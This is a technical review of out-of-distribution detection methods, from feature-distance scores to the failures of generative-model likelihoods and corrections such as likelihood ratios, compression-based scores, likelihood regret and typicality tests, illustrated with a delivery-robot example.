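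Nearest-neighbour scores make no assumption about the shape of the clouds. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale every feature vector to length 1, store the vectors of the training data, and score a new input by its distance to the k-th closest one:

s(x) = ‖z − z_(k)‖.

The score assumes only that unfamiliar inputs lie further from the stored data than familiar ones do. Choosing k takes more care for a policy than for a classifier because consecutive camera frames are almost identical. If the delivery robot once stood outside a glass door for a minute, recording ten frames a second, its log has about 600 near-copies of that view. With any k below 600, the view will then count as very familiar, even though the robot stopped there only once. Keeping only one frame every few seconds reduces both this problem and the memory the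 score needs.

Liu and colleagues compared four of these scores on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The figures are averages over six OOD datasets, including textures, house numbers and scenes, and the detection rates are measured at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Score | Detection rate, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | Detection rate, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 49% | 0.909 | 20% | 0.755 |
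| ODIN | 64% | 0.911 | 25% | 0.774 |
| Energy | 67% | 0.919 | 26% | 0.796 |
| Mahalanobis | 63% | 0.933 | 46% | 0.841 |

On CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis detected more than twice as many OOD images as softmax, though it had extra tuning that softmax and energy don't need. The average rankings don't hold on every dataset. With the CIFAR-10 network, softmax had a higher AUROC than energy on textures (0.885 versus 0.852).

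Most of these OOD images differ plainly from the training data. The Mahalanobis distance performs poorly on near OOD, as *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) confirmed on a standard benchmark. That paper improved both the plain and the relative distance by adjusting the covariance matrix. Detector rankings also change with how the network was trained, according to *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), which compared 21 detectors on 56 networks of the same architecture.

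### Testing the premise

These scores all depend on a network trained only on familiar inputs reacting differently to unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues argue that there is no reason to expect this in general. A feature distance measures whether an input has unusual features, and a softmax score measures whether the network is uncertain between known labels. Neither measure always shows whether the input comes from another distribution.

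Li and colleagues first asked how much information about novelty the features contain. They used four networks trained on ImageNet-1K, two convolutional and two transformers, and trained a linear classifier on each network's features to separate ID from OOD images. They call this classifier an oracle because it is trained on examples of the same OOD data it must later recognise, which no real detector has. On difficult collections such as ImageNet-OOD, even the oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly. They treat the remaining error as irreducible for any score based on those features.

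This is a good estimate of the limit but not a proven bound. If the OOD features formed a ring around the ID features, no straight line would separate them, but distance from the centre would separate them perfectly. The oracle also used features from only one late layer, and other layers may retain information that this layer has lost.

The network that Li and colleagues trained on airplanes, cats and trucks lost information that its task didn't require. It classified those three classes with 95% accuracy, but its features for dogs overlapped those for cats. Many policies resemble this network more than one trained on 1,000 classes. The delivery robot chooses among four actions, and every floor in its training data was safe to drive on. Its task didn't require features that distinguish ice from polished tiles, so the distance between their features may be small when the robot needs a warning.

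A second source of error was that useful features were present but had too little weight. Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis to ID and OOD features together. This method finds the directions in which data varies most. They kept between 32 and 256 of these directions, choosing the number that gave the best Mahalanobis AUROC, which raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average.

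Extra directions make unusual inputs harder to detect. For data that fits the Gaussian assumption, the squared Mahalanobis distance over d features has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √(2d). With 512 features, the mean is 512 and the standard deviation is 32. An input that is four standard deviations out in one direction and typical in the rest scores only about 15 higher on average, a difference that ordinary variation easily hides. With 32 features, the standard deviation is 8, so the same difference is nearly two standard deviations.

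A builder can't copy this selection because it used the OOD data. The 32 directions that worked best on ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals. Relative Mahalanobis is meant to reduce irrelevant variation using only ID data, but on the transformers it gave almost no improvement over the plain distance and sometimes did worse.

Li and colleagues found that logit-based scores poorly distinguish ambiguous inputs from novel ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct and the network spreads its probability among them. These photographs are in-distribution, yet the scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The same problem arises in a policy at the robot's junction.

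The opposite error, missing an OOD input, was also common. A small network trained to tell cars from trucks labelled dogs as trucks, with the same confidence it had for real trucks. Across 14 larger networks and three OOD collections, softmax scores detected about a third of the OOD images, and maximum logit and energy scores detected fewer than 40%, all at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

In a language test, a network had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At that same false-alarm rate, the scores detected at most 5% of sentence pairs taken from image captions, which is no better than random alarms. This is weaker evidence against the scores than it seems, because the caption pairs use the same three labels as the training data. They are a covariate shift, so a detector that raises no alarm may be right if the network still answers correctly.

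Li and colleagues also tested several proposed remedies:

- **Larger networks.** More training data and larger models helped, but slowly. On ImageNet-OOD, the oracle still had an error of more than 5 percentage points with the largest network, which had learned from internet-scale data.
- **Combined scores.** Adding a softmax score to a Mahalanobis score helped on textures for some networks, but gave no clear advantage on the other two collections.
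- **An extra "other" class.** This worked only for outliers similar to those in training. A network trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other", could reject bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.
- **Uncertainty about the network's parameters.** Many settings of the parameters may fit the training data, and disagreement among them could signal novelty. As the training data grew, the disagreement shrank, and detection got worse. That experiment varied only the last layer, so whole networks trained separately might retain more disagreement.

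*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) responds to this argument by calling its own findings complementary and attributing part of the failure to a faulty benchmark, whose "OOD" set included a class from the training data. Correcting the fault raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911, so some failures are due more to the test than to the score. The two papers agree that OOD examples reveal differences that ID-only scores miss, and that dividing by the covariance can be harmful. When Li and colleagues gradually replaced Σ with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike, detection of ImageNet-OOD improved steadily. With the identity matrix, (2, 0) and (0, 2) from the earlier example would both have a squared distance of 4.

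Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that no method can learn to detect OOD data in every case, even when the ID and OOD regions never overlap. Learning becomes possible if a gap wider than some known distance τ always separates the regions. Their procedure accepts an input only if it could not be OOD under any arrangement that fits the training data. With a guaranteed gap, this reduces to accepting inputs within τ of a training example, which is a nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1. Garov and Chaudhuri consider such a gap plausible in the features of a suitably trained network, though training did not produce one between dogs and cats, which overlap.

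The features can be uninformative outside image recognition too. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors in 264 settings on networks that predict material properties. Every detector that didn't use OOD labels had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance. A supervised probe reached only 0.554, which suggests that better distance formulas would have helped little.

Engineers can run a version of the oracle test before choosing a score. For the delivery robot, they would record a few hundred images of the situations that worry them, such as wet floors, ramps and snow, and fit a linear classifier to the policy's features for these and for ordinary corridors. They should then test the classifier on images from other days and places, because it may have learned to recognise the recording session instead. If the AUROC is close to 0.5, the policy's features probably don't contain the difference, and the engineers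 should compute distances in the features of a separate network with broad pre-training. If the classifier does well but the Mahalanobis distance does badly, the policy's features contain the difference, and the engineers should choose better directions or a different distance.

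## Why a generative model's likelihood can fail as a novelty score

A policy's features keep only what its task requires, so they may not distinguish ice from polished tiles. A model trained to model the inputs themselves, without labels or actions, is less likely to drop information.

### Density as a measure of familiarity

Engineers usually train generative models to produce new examples, but many of these models also assign a density p(x), or likelihood, to every possible input x. The probability of a small region is roughly the density there times the region's volume, so a tiny region can have a very high density but almost no probability.

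Training raises the average log p(x) of the training examples. Densities must integrate to 1 over all possible inputs, so raising them in one place lowers them in another. Unfamiliar inputs should therefore end up with low densities, and a natural novelty score is

s(x) = −log p(x).

In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed using density in this way to check neural networks. Engineers would apply the idea to a robot by training a generative model on the camera images in the policy's log.

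Early tests on images used three types of model. An autoregressive model, such as PixelCNN, predicts each pixel from the ones before it. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it, which yields an approximate density. A normalizing flow, such as Glow or RealNVP, is a reversible network f that turns an image into a list of numbers of the same length. Training pushes these numbers to look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian. A flow gives an exact density:

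log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

The first term is the Gaussian log density of the network's output. The second, the volume term, measures how strongly the network stretches the space around x.

### Higher likelihood for unfamiliar images

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained one Glow model on CIFAR-10 and another on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. They then used the models to score other images in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image. This is a rescaled novelty score, so a lower number means a more familiar image.

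| Images scored | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| New images from the training collection | 3.46 | 2.96 |
| House numbers (SVHN) / handwritten digits (MNIST) | 2.39 | 1.83 |
| A single flat colour | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Random noise | 15.77 | 8.69 |

The CIFAR-10 model gave higher densities to images of house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 images. The gap was about 1.07 bits per value, or some 3,300 bits across the 3,072 values in an image. PixelCNN and a VAE showed the same effect on both pairs of datasets. The gap was present throughout training, and averaging the densities of five Glow models barely changed it. The effect runs in one direction only, since a model trained on house numbers gave lower densities to CIFAR-10 images.

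Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, found the same failure independently. The densities from a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 test images with an AUROC of 0.075, and a VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST separated handwritten digits with an AUROC of 0.42. Reversing the score would not help, because it would raise the Glow model's AUROC on house numbers to 0.925 but lower its AUROC on random noise from 1.00 to 0.

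For a robot, the flat-colour result may be the most worrying. A broken camera that sends a uniform grey frame could get a lower novelty score than any real corridor. A snow-covered courtyard might also score low because it looks close to a uniform white frame.

### The effect in a Gaussian

A simple model reproduces the effect without any neural network. Suppose each of 3,072 input values is an independent draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model is exactly that distribution. Its log density is

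log p(x) = −(d/2) log 2π − ½ Σ x_i², with d = 3,072.

When the mean is 0, the average of x_i² is the variance, so each value lowers the log density by half the variance on average. This is 0.5 for ID data, which has variance 1, and 0.125 for OOD data with mean 0 and variance 0.25, such as an image with its contrast turned down. The average log density is therefore higher for the OOD data by 0.375 per value, or 1,152 nats (natural-log units) over all 3,072 values. It is about −3,207 for the OOD data and −4,359 for the ID data.

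The log density of ID inputs has a standard deviation of only about 39 nats, which is much smaller than the gap between the mean log densities of ID and OOD inputs. Nearly every OOD input therefore scores as more familiar than nearly every ID input. In 10 dimensions the gap would be 3.75 nats and the standard deviation 2.2, so the failure gets worse as the number of dimensions rises.

An input of all zeros has the highest density, but the model would practically never generate it, because the squares of its 3,072 draws almost always add up to about 3,072. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) bases its proposed fix on this difference between high density and high probability.

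### Variance and local pixels

Nalisnick and colleagues extended this kind of calculation to a trained flow. Let q be the OOD distribution and p* the training distribution, and suppose both have the same mean. Approximating log p by a quadratic around that mean gives

E_q[log p(x)] − E_p*[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr{H (Σ_q − Σ_p*)},

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of log p, and Σ_q and Σ_p* are the covariance matrices of the two distributions. Where log p curves downwards, data with a smaller variance gets a higher density. In the Gaussian example H is minus the identity matrix, and the formula gives 1,152 exactly.

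House numbers and CIFAR-10 images have similar average pixel values, but house numbers vary less in all three colour channels. A Glow variant whose volume term is the same for every image should therefore assign house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images, whatever the network's parameters. Moving the pixels of real images towards mid-grey also raised their likelihood, as predicted.

The quadratic is a crude approximation that treats the data as a single cluster. In *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019) trained a flow on points from two separate clusters in the plane and then scored points from the empty area between them. With the usual single Gaussian as the flow's target, the average log density was −3.25 for the training data and −4.87 for the points in between. With a two-peaked target, the average for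 the points in between fell to −40.11. Separate clusters can't be the whole cause of the failure, though, because models trained on a single class of clothing still gave digits a relatively high likelihood.

The variance argument also leaves out the volume term of an ordinary Glow model, which differs from image to image. When Nalisnick and colleagues split the density into its two terms, the Gaussian term was slightly lower for house numbers, as it should be for out-of-distribution images. But the volume term was higher by a larger margin, so house numbers received the higher likelihood overall.

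Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, explain where the extra volume comes from. Each layer of these flows splits the image into visible and hidden pixels. A small network reads the visible ones and outputs a shift t and a scale s for each hidden one, and the layer computes

y = (x_hidden + t) · exp(s).

The volume term is the sum of the s values. Large values of s raise it, but they also magnify the prediction error, x_hidden + t, which lowers the Gaussian term. A large s therefore raises the likelihood only when −t predicts the hidden pixel accurately. If the error is ten times smaller, the layer can scale it up ten times more, which adds log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats for that pixel.

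Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so a network can predict a hidden pixel without information about what the image shows. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow on images of clothing and found that it predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits just as well. Large plain areas are especially easy to predict, which is consistent with the high likelihood of flat-coloured images.

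They then narrowed the small networks to stop them from simply copying neighbouring pixels. On Fashion-MNIST this reversed the order, giving clothing a higher likelihood than digits. The change also helped in a flow trained on celebrity photographs, but house numbers still got a slightly higher likelihood than the photographs.

### Entropy and thin regions

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, show that a low density reflects two different things. For data from any distribution Q, the average log density under a model P is

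E_Q[log p(x)] = −KL(Q‖P) − H[Q].

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how badly the model P fits Q, and is zero if the two match. The entropy H[Q] measures how spread out the data from Q is, and does not depend on the model. A novelty score should depend only on the first term, but −log p(x), averaged over Q, is the sum of both. The Gaussian example gives the two terms separately, in nats.

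| Data | Divergence from the model | Entropy | Average log density |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID, variance 1 | 0 | 4,359 | −4,359 |
| OOD, variance 0.25 | 977 | 2,230 | −3,207 |

The OOD data's poor fit to the model lowers its average log-likelihood by 977 nats, but its lower entropy raises it by 2,129. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also give a lower bound on how often a random OOD input gets a higher density than a random ID input, which is above 99.8% in this example.

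They did not measure the two terms on real images because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions. House numbers do look simpler than CIFAR-10 images, and the direction of the failures fits this explanation. A model trained on the more complicated collection gives the simpler one too high a likelihood, not the other way around.

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) addresses why these models give simple OOD images high densities yet never generate such images. The paper attributes this to low intrinsic dimension, meaning that the data can vary in only a few directions around each point. The high density then fills a region so thin that it holds almost no probability. For instance, a region with a width of 0.001 in ten directions and 1 in the rest has a volume of 10⁻³⁰, so even a density of 10²⁰ gives it a probability of only 10⁻¹⁰. A detector that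 used both density and estimated dimension clearly beat density alone. This result supports the paper's explanation but is also consistent with one based on entropy.

### The choice of coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that likelihood could still fail as a novelty score even with unlimited data and no modelling error, because a density depends on how the input is represented.

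Suppose an input is a single brightness x between 0 and 1, and its true density is p(x) = 2x. The density is 1.8 at x = 0.9 and 0.6 at x = 0.3, so the darker input looks more novel. If an engineer stores y = x⁴ instead, no information is lost, but the density is divided by the derivative 4x³ and becomes 1/(2x²). It is now 0.62 for the brighter input and 5.6 for the darker one, so the brighter input looks more novel, even though both densities are exact.

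Anyone who uses low density as a sign of novelty therefore assumes that the chosen coordinates are the relevant ones. Li and colleagues point out that the ratio p(x | OOD)/p(x) doesn't depend on the coordinates, because changing them multiplies both densities by the same factor. But computing the ratio requires some idea of what the OOD data looks like.

A model that fits the data worse can be a better detector. In one example, ID data comes from a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD data from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The correct model's density peaks at 0 and separates the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.86. If the peak moves far to the left, the model fits the ID data very badly, but its density falls steadily from left to right across both groups, and the AUROC rises to 0.92.

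### How much is model error

According to Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's summary, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) argue that poor model fit is the most likely cause. They assume that the process that generated the training data could never produce the OOD images. A perfect model would then give those images a density of zero, so any high density must be an error.

*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) uses a small example to show how such errors arise. A single Gaussian fitted to data with separate peaks has its highest density in the gap between them, where the data hardly ever falls. Testing the model on held-out ID data would not reveal which OOD inputs it assigns too much likelihood, because the test set contains no OOD inputs.

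Most of the explanations are compatible. Low variance and low intrinsic dimension are both ways for data to be simple, which lowers its entropy, and local pixel prediction explains how a flow can fit simple images it wasn't trained on. The disagreement is over whether a perfect model would also fail, which depends on whether the ID and OOD distributions overlap. In the Gaussian example they overlap, since any list of numbers is possible under both, and the perfect model fails. If they don't overlap, the divergence in Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's formula is infinite and a perfect model would detect every OOD input. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that model error may be part of the cause, because no one observes such extreme values in practice.

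The experiment with narrowed networks suggests that error does play a part. Both versions of the flow gave clothing about the same likelihood but gave digits different likelihoods. Each image has only one true density, so at least one version must be wrong about digits, and we can't tell which from the training objective. Kirichenko and colleagues also prove that for any density and any finite set of OOD inputs, there is another density that is identical on the training examples and arbitrarily high on the OOD inputs.

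Choi and colleagues found further evidence of error when they trained five Glow models separately and penalised images on which the models' likelihoods differed. The AUROC for house numbers rose from 0.075 to 1.00. If all five models had learned the true density, their likelihoods would have been the same. However, *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) reports that a different test based on deep generative models works well in the settings where raw likelihood failed, and concludes that the earlier failures do not prove that the models were badly fitted.

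### Diffusion models and other inputs

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, have replaced flows in most image generation. Li and colleagues tested a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet-1K, using its error at removing noise as the novelty score because this error approximates a bound on the likelihood. The score did reasonably well on photographs of plants and animals but failed badly on a collection of textures. The model often removed noise accurately from texture images, although it had never trained on them. It had learned to remove noise from images in general, much as flows learn to predict neighbouring pixels in general.

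A better generative model isn't reliably a better detector either. Li and colleagues trained RealNVP flows of several sizes on celebrity photographs and tested them on CIFAR-10. As the likelihood of the celebrity photographs improved, the AUROC eventually fell. The failure may be weaker in other types of model. The 2024 paper on intrinsic dimension reports that energy-based models, which learn an unnormalised density, performed best among likelihood-based detectors.

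Likelihood does better on inputs that are not images. Choi and colleagues trained a VAE only on normal credit card transactions, and its likelihood separated out fraudulent ones with an AUROC of 0.946. Kirichenko and colleagues found that flows trained on tables of measurements gave in-distribution data the higher likelihood. A robot's joint readings are more like these tables than like photographs. But a jammed joint or a frozen sensor can vary less than usual and so get a higher likelihood than normal operation, so engineers should test for these faults separately.

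For camera images, engineers can fit the density to features instead of pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows on features from a network that had learned to classify ImageNet. The flow for CIFAR-10 detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.73, and the flows for house numbers and celebrity photographs detected the other datasets almost perfectly. Each image had 1,792 feature values, compared with 3,072 pixel values, so the reduction in dimensions alone is unlikely to explain the gain. But a density model of features cannot detect a difference that the features do not preserve.

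## Correcting likelihood scores with ratios, typicality and input complexity

The likelihood a generative model assigns to an input depends on how simple the input is as well as how well it matches the training data. Since 2019, researchers have tried to separate these two effects without replacing the model. Most of their scores subtract a second likelihood from the first. Others check whether the input's likelihood is typical of the training data rather than whether it is high.

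### Subtracting a background model

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found the problem in DNA data. A classifier can assign a short DNA fragment to a known class of bacteria, but they cite estimates that 60% to 80% of sequences belong to unidentified bacteria. They trained a recurrent network on ten classes discovered before 2011 to predict each letter of a 250-letter fragment from the letters before it. The network's likelihood separated fragments of these classes from fragments of classes discovered after 2016 with an AUROC of only 0.626. The likelihood mostly followed the share of the letters G and C in a fragment, which varies widely between bacteria but can be the same in unrelated ones. The black background had a similar effect in Fashion-MNIST, where an image's log-likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with its share of black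 pixels.

Their remedy treats an input as a background part x_B and a semantic part x_S, generated independently, so that p(x) = p(x_B) p(x_S). A second model, p₀, learns only the background. With the sign flipped so that higher means less familiar, the score is

s(x) = log p₀(x) − log p(x) = [log p₀(x_B) − log p(x_B)] + [log p₀(x_S) − log p(x_S)].

If both models fit the background equally well, the first bracket is close to zero and the score depends almost entirely on the semantic part. The method doesn't require labels for which letters or pixels are background, because the subtraction uses the whole input.

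To train p₀, Ren and colleagues use the same architecture and data, but replace each letter or pixel value with a different random one with a fixed probability. A probability of 10% to 20%, which breaks up longer patterns but largely preserves the overall composition, worked in most of their experiments. Penalizing large weights also helped in some cases.

| Training data | OOD data | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, ratio |
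|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.095 | 0.930 |
| Older bacteria | Newer bacteria | 0.626 | 0.755 |

On DNA, the ratio had an AUROC of 0.755, higher than every method it was compared with, including an average of 20 classifiers (0.695) and the Mahalanobis distance (0.525). A detector with that AUROC would still raise many false alarms. The ratio worked better on bacteria that were genetically further from the known classes, consistent with the usual pattern that far-OOD inputs are easier to detect than near-OOD ones.

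The method needs some OOD data to choose the replacement rate, though not for training. Ren and colleagues used a separate OOD set for each task, such as images of letters for the clothing model and bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016 for DNA. They report that simulated OOD data can be used instead. The method also assumes that unfamiliar inputs share their background with the training data and differ in content. A uniform grey camera frame, which is all background, doesn't fit that assumption.

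An ideal classifier trained to tell real inputs from corrupted ones would compute the same ratio, because its log-odds equal log p(x) − log p₀(x) when the two groups are equally large. Ren and colleagues trained such a classifier on Fashion-MNIST, and its AUROC for detecting digits was 0.455. They suggest that the features that reveal corruption may not help with other unfamiliar images. So a ratio that is correct on real and corrupted data can be badly wrong on other inputs, where its success depends on how each model extrapolates.

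### Subtracting the compressed length

In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) tested whether simplicity raises likelihood. They averaged the pixels of random-noise images over larger and larger blocks and scored the results with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. The likelihood rose at every step, up to a single flat colour. They then measured the complexity of real images by the size of a losslessly compressed copy. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was −0.90 or stronger with every compressor they used.

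Their score subtracts one from the other:

s(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x).

Both terms are in bits per dimension, and L(x) is the compressed size in bits divided by the number of values in the image. The figures below are invented examples for a hypothetical model trained on the delivery robot's corridor images.

| Input | −log₂ p(x) | L(x) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corridor | 3.5 | 5.0 | −1.5 |
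| Uniform grey frame | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Random noise | 9.4 | 8.1 | 1.3 |

Likelihood alone ranks the grey frame as the most familiar of the three. After the subtraction, the corridor frame ranks first, because the model encodes corridors in far fewer bits than a general-purpose compressor does and has no such advantage on the other two frames.

This score is also a likelihood ratio, because a compressor that stores an image in n bits in effect gives it a probability of 2⁻ⁿ and so takes the place of p₀. There is no second model to train and no rate to tune. The table gives the AUROC for models trained on CIFAR-10, with FLIF as the compressor.

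| Images scored | Glow, likelihood | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat colours | 0.024 | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

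The correction works when the OOD images are simpler than the training images, but does much less for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, whose photographs are about as complex as CIFAR-10's. The last row should be 0.5, since those images are in-distribution. Serrà and colleagues compared every set with Glow's training images, which it had fitted slightly better than unseen ones. Part of Glow's 0.736 on CIFAR-100 is therefore probably due to overfitting.

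The method needs no tuning, but its results depend on the choice of compressor. On house numbers, the Glow score had an AUROC of 0.787 with PNG and 0.974 with JPEG2000. When the model was trained on clothing and tested on digits, the AUROC was 0.841 with PNG and only 0.493 with JPEG2000. FLIF did well on both pairs, but a builder without OOD examples would have had no way to choose among the three compressors.

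### Likelihood regret

Xiao, Yan and Amit found in *Likelihood Regret* (2020) that both ratios can fail with a variational autoencoder (VAE). For a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, the background-model ratio had an AUROC of 0.265 on house numbers. The compression score had an AUROC of 0.912 on house numbers with PNG, but only 0.032 on random noise.

They attribute the background model's failure to the VAE compressing each image into a short code, which smooths out the pixel-level detail that the ratio compares. For noise, they say that a VAE's likelihoods differ much less between datasets than those of Glow or PixelCNN, so the large compressed size of a noise image outweighs the likelihood. This second explanation is doubtful. They report an average of 5.98 bits per value for noise, but no model can average fewer than 8 bits on uniformly random 8-bit values, so the figure is probably in nats. If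 the score then subtracted a compressed size in bits, the mixed units would account for at least part of the failure.

Likelihood regret uses the VAE's own structure. The encoder turns an input into a distribution q(z|x) over codes z, and the decoder turns a code back into an image. Training maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood,

ELBO(x) = E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x)‖p(z)).

The first term measures how well the decoder rebuilds the image, and the second is a penalty for codes that stray from a fixed prior distribution p(z). To score an input, Xiao and colleagues take three steps:

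1. Estimate the log-likelihood of x with the trained encoder and decoder.
2. Freeze the decoder and adjust the encoder by gradient steps to maximise the bound for x alone.
3. Estimate the log-likelihood again and subtract the first estimate from the second.

The difference is the regret. Training has already fitted the encoder to familiar inputs, so adjusting it further should help little on them and more on unfamiliar ones. The decoder has to stay frozen because it could otherwise learn to reproduce any single image. When Xiao and colleagues adjusted both the encoder and the decoder, the AUROC fell to 0.195 for house numbers and 0.002 for noise.

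With the decoder frozen, the CIFAR-10 VAE separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.875, compared with 0.193 for plain likelihood. For noise, the AUROC was 0.994. The score was weaker on celebrity faces (0.714) and photographs of scenes (0.691), which resemble CIFAR-10 in texture. The score relies on the encoder handling unfamiliar inputs worse than the decoder could, which may not be true of images with the same textures.

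The calculation took just under 0.3 seconds per image on average. A policy that acts ten times a second has 0.1 seconds per decision, so a robot could score only occasional frames unless faster hardware or fewer gradient steps cut the calculation to 0.1 seconds.

### The typical set

Ratio methods modify the likelihood score, while typicality tests keep it and check whether it is typical of the training data, because an unusually high likelihood can be as suspicious as a low one.

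The earlier Gaussian example has 3,072 independent values, each with variance 1. The log density at an input x is lower than at the mode, the all-zero input, by ‖x‖²/2, where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared values. That sum is about 3,072 for a typical draw, so the log density at the mode is about 1,536 nats higher. But a typical draw lies about √3,072 ≈ 55.4 from the mode, and the probability that a draw falls within 50 of it is less than one in ten trillion.

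The typical set contains the inputs whose negative log density is close to its average, the entropy H:

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε.

For this Gaussian the condition reduces to ½ |‖x‖² − 3,072| ≤ ε. With ε = 100 nats, it holds in a thin shell 53.6 to 57.2 from the mode, which contains about 99% of all draws. The mode exceeds the limit by 1,436 nats, and low-contrast data with variance 0.25, which has ‖x‖² near 768, exceeds it by about 1,052.

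*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* turns this into a test for a batch of M inputs. The test statistic is the gap between the batch's average negative log-likelihood and the entropy:

ε̂ = | (1/M) Σ −log p(x_m) − Ĥ |.

Nobody can compute the entropy of a deep generative model exactly, so Ĥ approximates it with the average negative log-likelihood of the training data. To set the threshold, the engineer bootstraps held-out ID data, drawing many batches of size M with replacement and computing ε̂ for each. The threshold is the 99th percentile of these values, which should give a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

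The test needs batches because real images vary much more in likelihood than draws from the Gaussian do. Suppose the average log-likelihood of OOD images is two standard deviations above that of ID images. Many single images then fall where the two groups overlap. The average of 25 independent images has one-fifth the standard deviation of a single image, so the same gap becomes ten standard deviations. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of the two-image batches of house numbers and all of the ten-image ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

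Serrà and colleagues tried the same idea on single images, scoring each by how far its log-likelihood was from the average. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.845 for house numbers but 0.458 for celebrity faces. Their comparison table also lists AUROCs of 0.140 and 0.420 for the batch test, but in the paper that introduced that test, these are the shares of two-image batches that the test flagged, so they aren't comparable with the rest of the table.

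Larger batches do not always make the typicality test reliable. A PixelCNN trained on clothing gave images of letters almost the same likelihoods as clothing, and the test detected only 1% of batches of 25 letter images. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it detected only about 20% of batches of 150 CIFAR-100 images. With Glow trained on celebrity faces, the average likelihood of CIFAR images was closer to the training average than that of new face images.

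Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem explain that typicality can miss OOD data because it depends only on the sum of the misfit and entropy terms, so a worse fit can cancel out a lower entropy. In the Gaussian, suppose half the values have variance 1.5 and the other half 0.5. The model then fits the data 221 nats worse, but the data's entropy is also 221 nats lower. The average log-likelihood is exactly that of ID data, so a typicality test would miss the change at any batch size.

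Consecutive frames from a robot's camera are nearly identical, so scores for batches of 25 consecutive frames vary far more than those for batches of 25 frames drawn at random from the calibration set. A threshold from the ordinary bootstrap would therefore be too low and would cause many false alarms.

### Testing the residuals for structure

A single image contains thousands of values, so in principle it can serve as its own batch. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* proposes a test of this kind, in which a model predicts each value in the image from the values before it. If the model fits the image, the prediction errors, or residuals, should be white noise, meaning they are uncorrelated with each other. When the image is unfamiliar, the model fails to explain some of its structure, which leaves the residuals correlated.

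The simplest version predicts with a linear formula fitted to the ID images, which is the same as fitting one multivariate Gaussian. After scaling the residuals to variance 1, the test computes

Q = d Σ ρ̂_l²,

where d is the number of values and ρ̂_l is the average product of residuals that are l places apart. A large Q means that the image is unfamiliar. For small colour photographs the sum includes only multiples of 96, the number of values in one row, because those lags compare each value with the ones directly below it, where neighbouring pixels are most likely to share structure.

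The test can detect inputs that typicality misses. If the residuals alternate between two values whose squares sum to 2, their squares average exactly 1, as for ID data, but residuals two places apart are identical. The test can miss other changes, such as the Gaussian with variances of 1.5 and 0.5, where Q barely changes because the values remain independent of each other.

With the linear model fitted to CIFAR-10, the test detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.02 for the same model's likelihood. On celebrity faces, it did worse than plain likelihood, with 0.67 against 0.77. The test's success on house numbers with only a linear model suggests that the standard pairs of datasets differ mainly in low-level statistics, which makes all good results on them less impressive, including those of the ratios.

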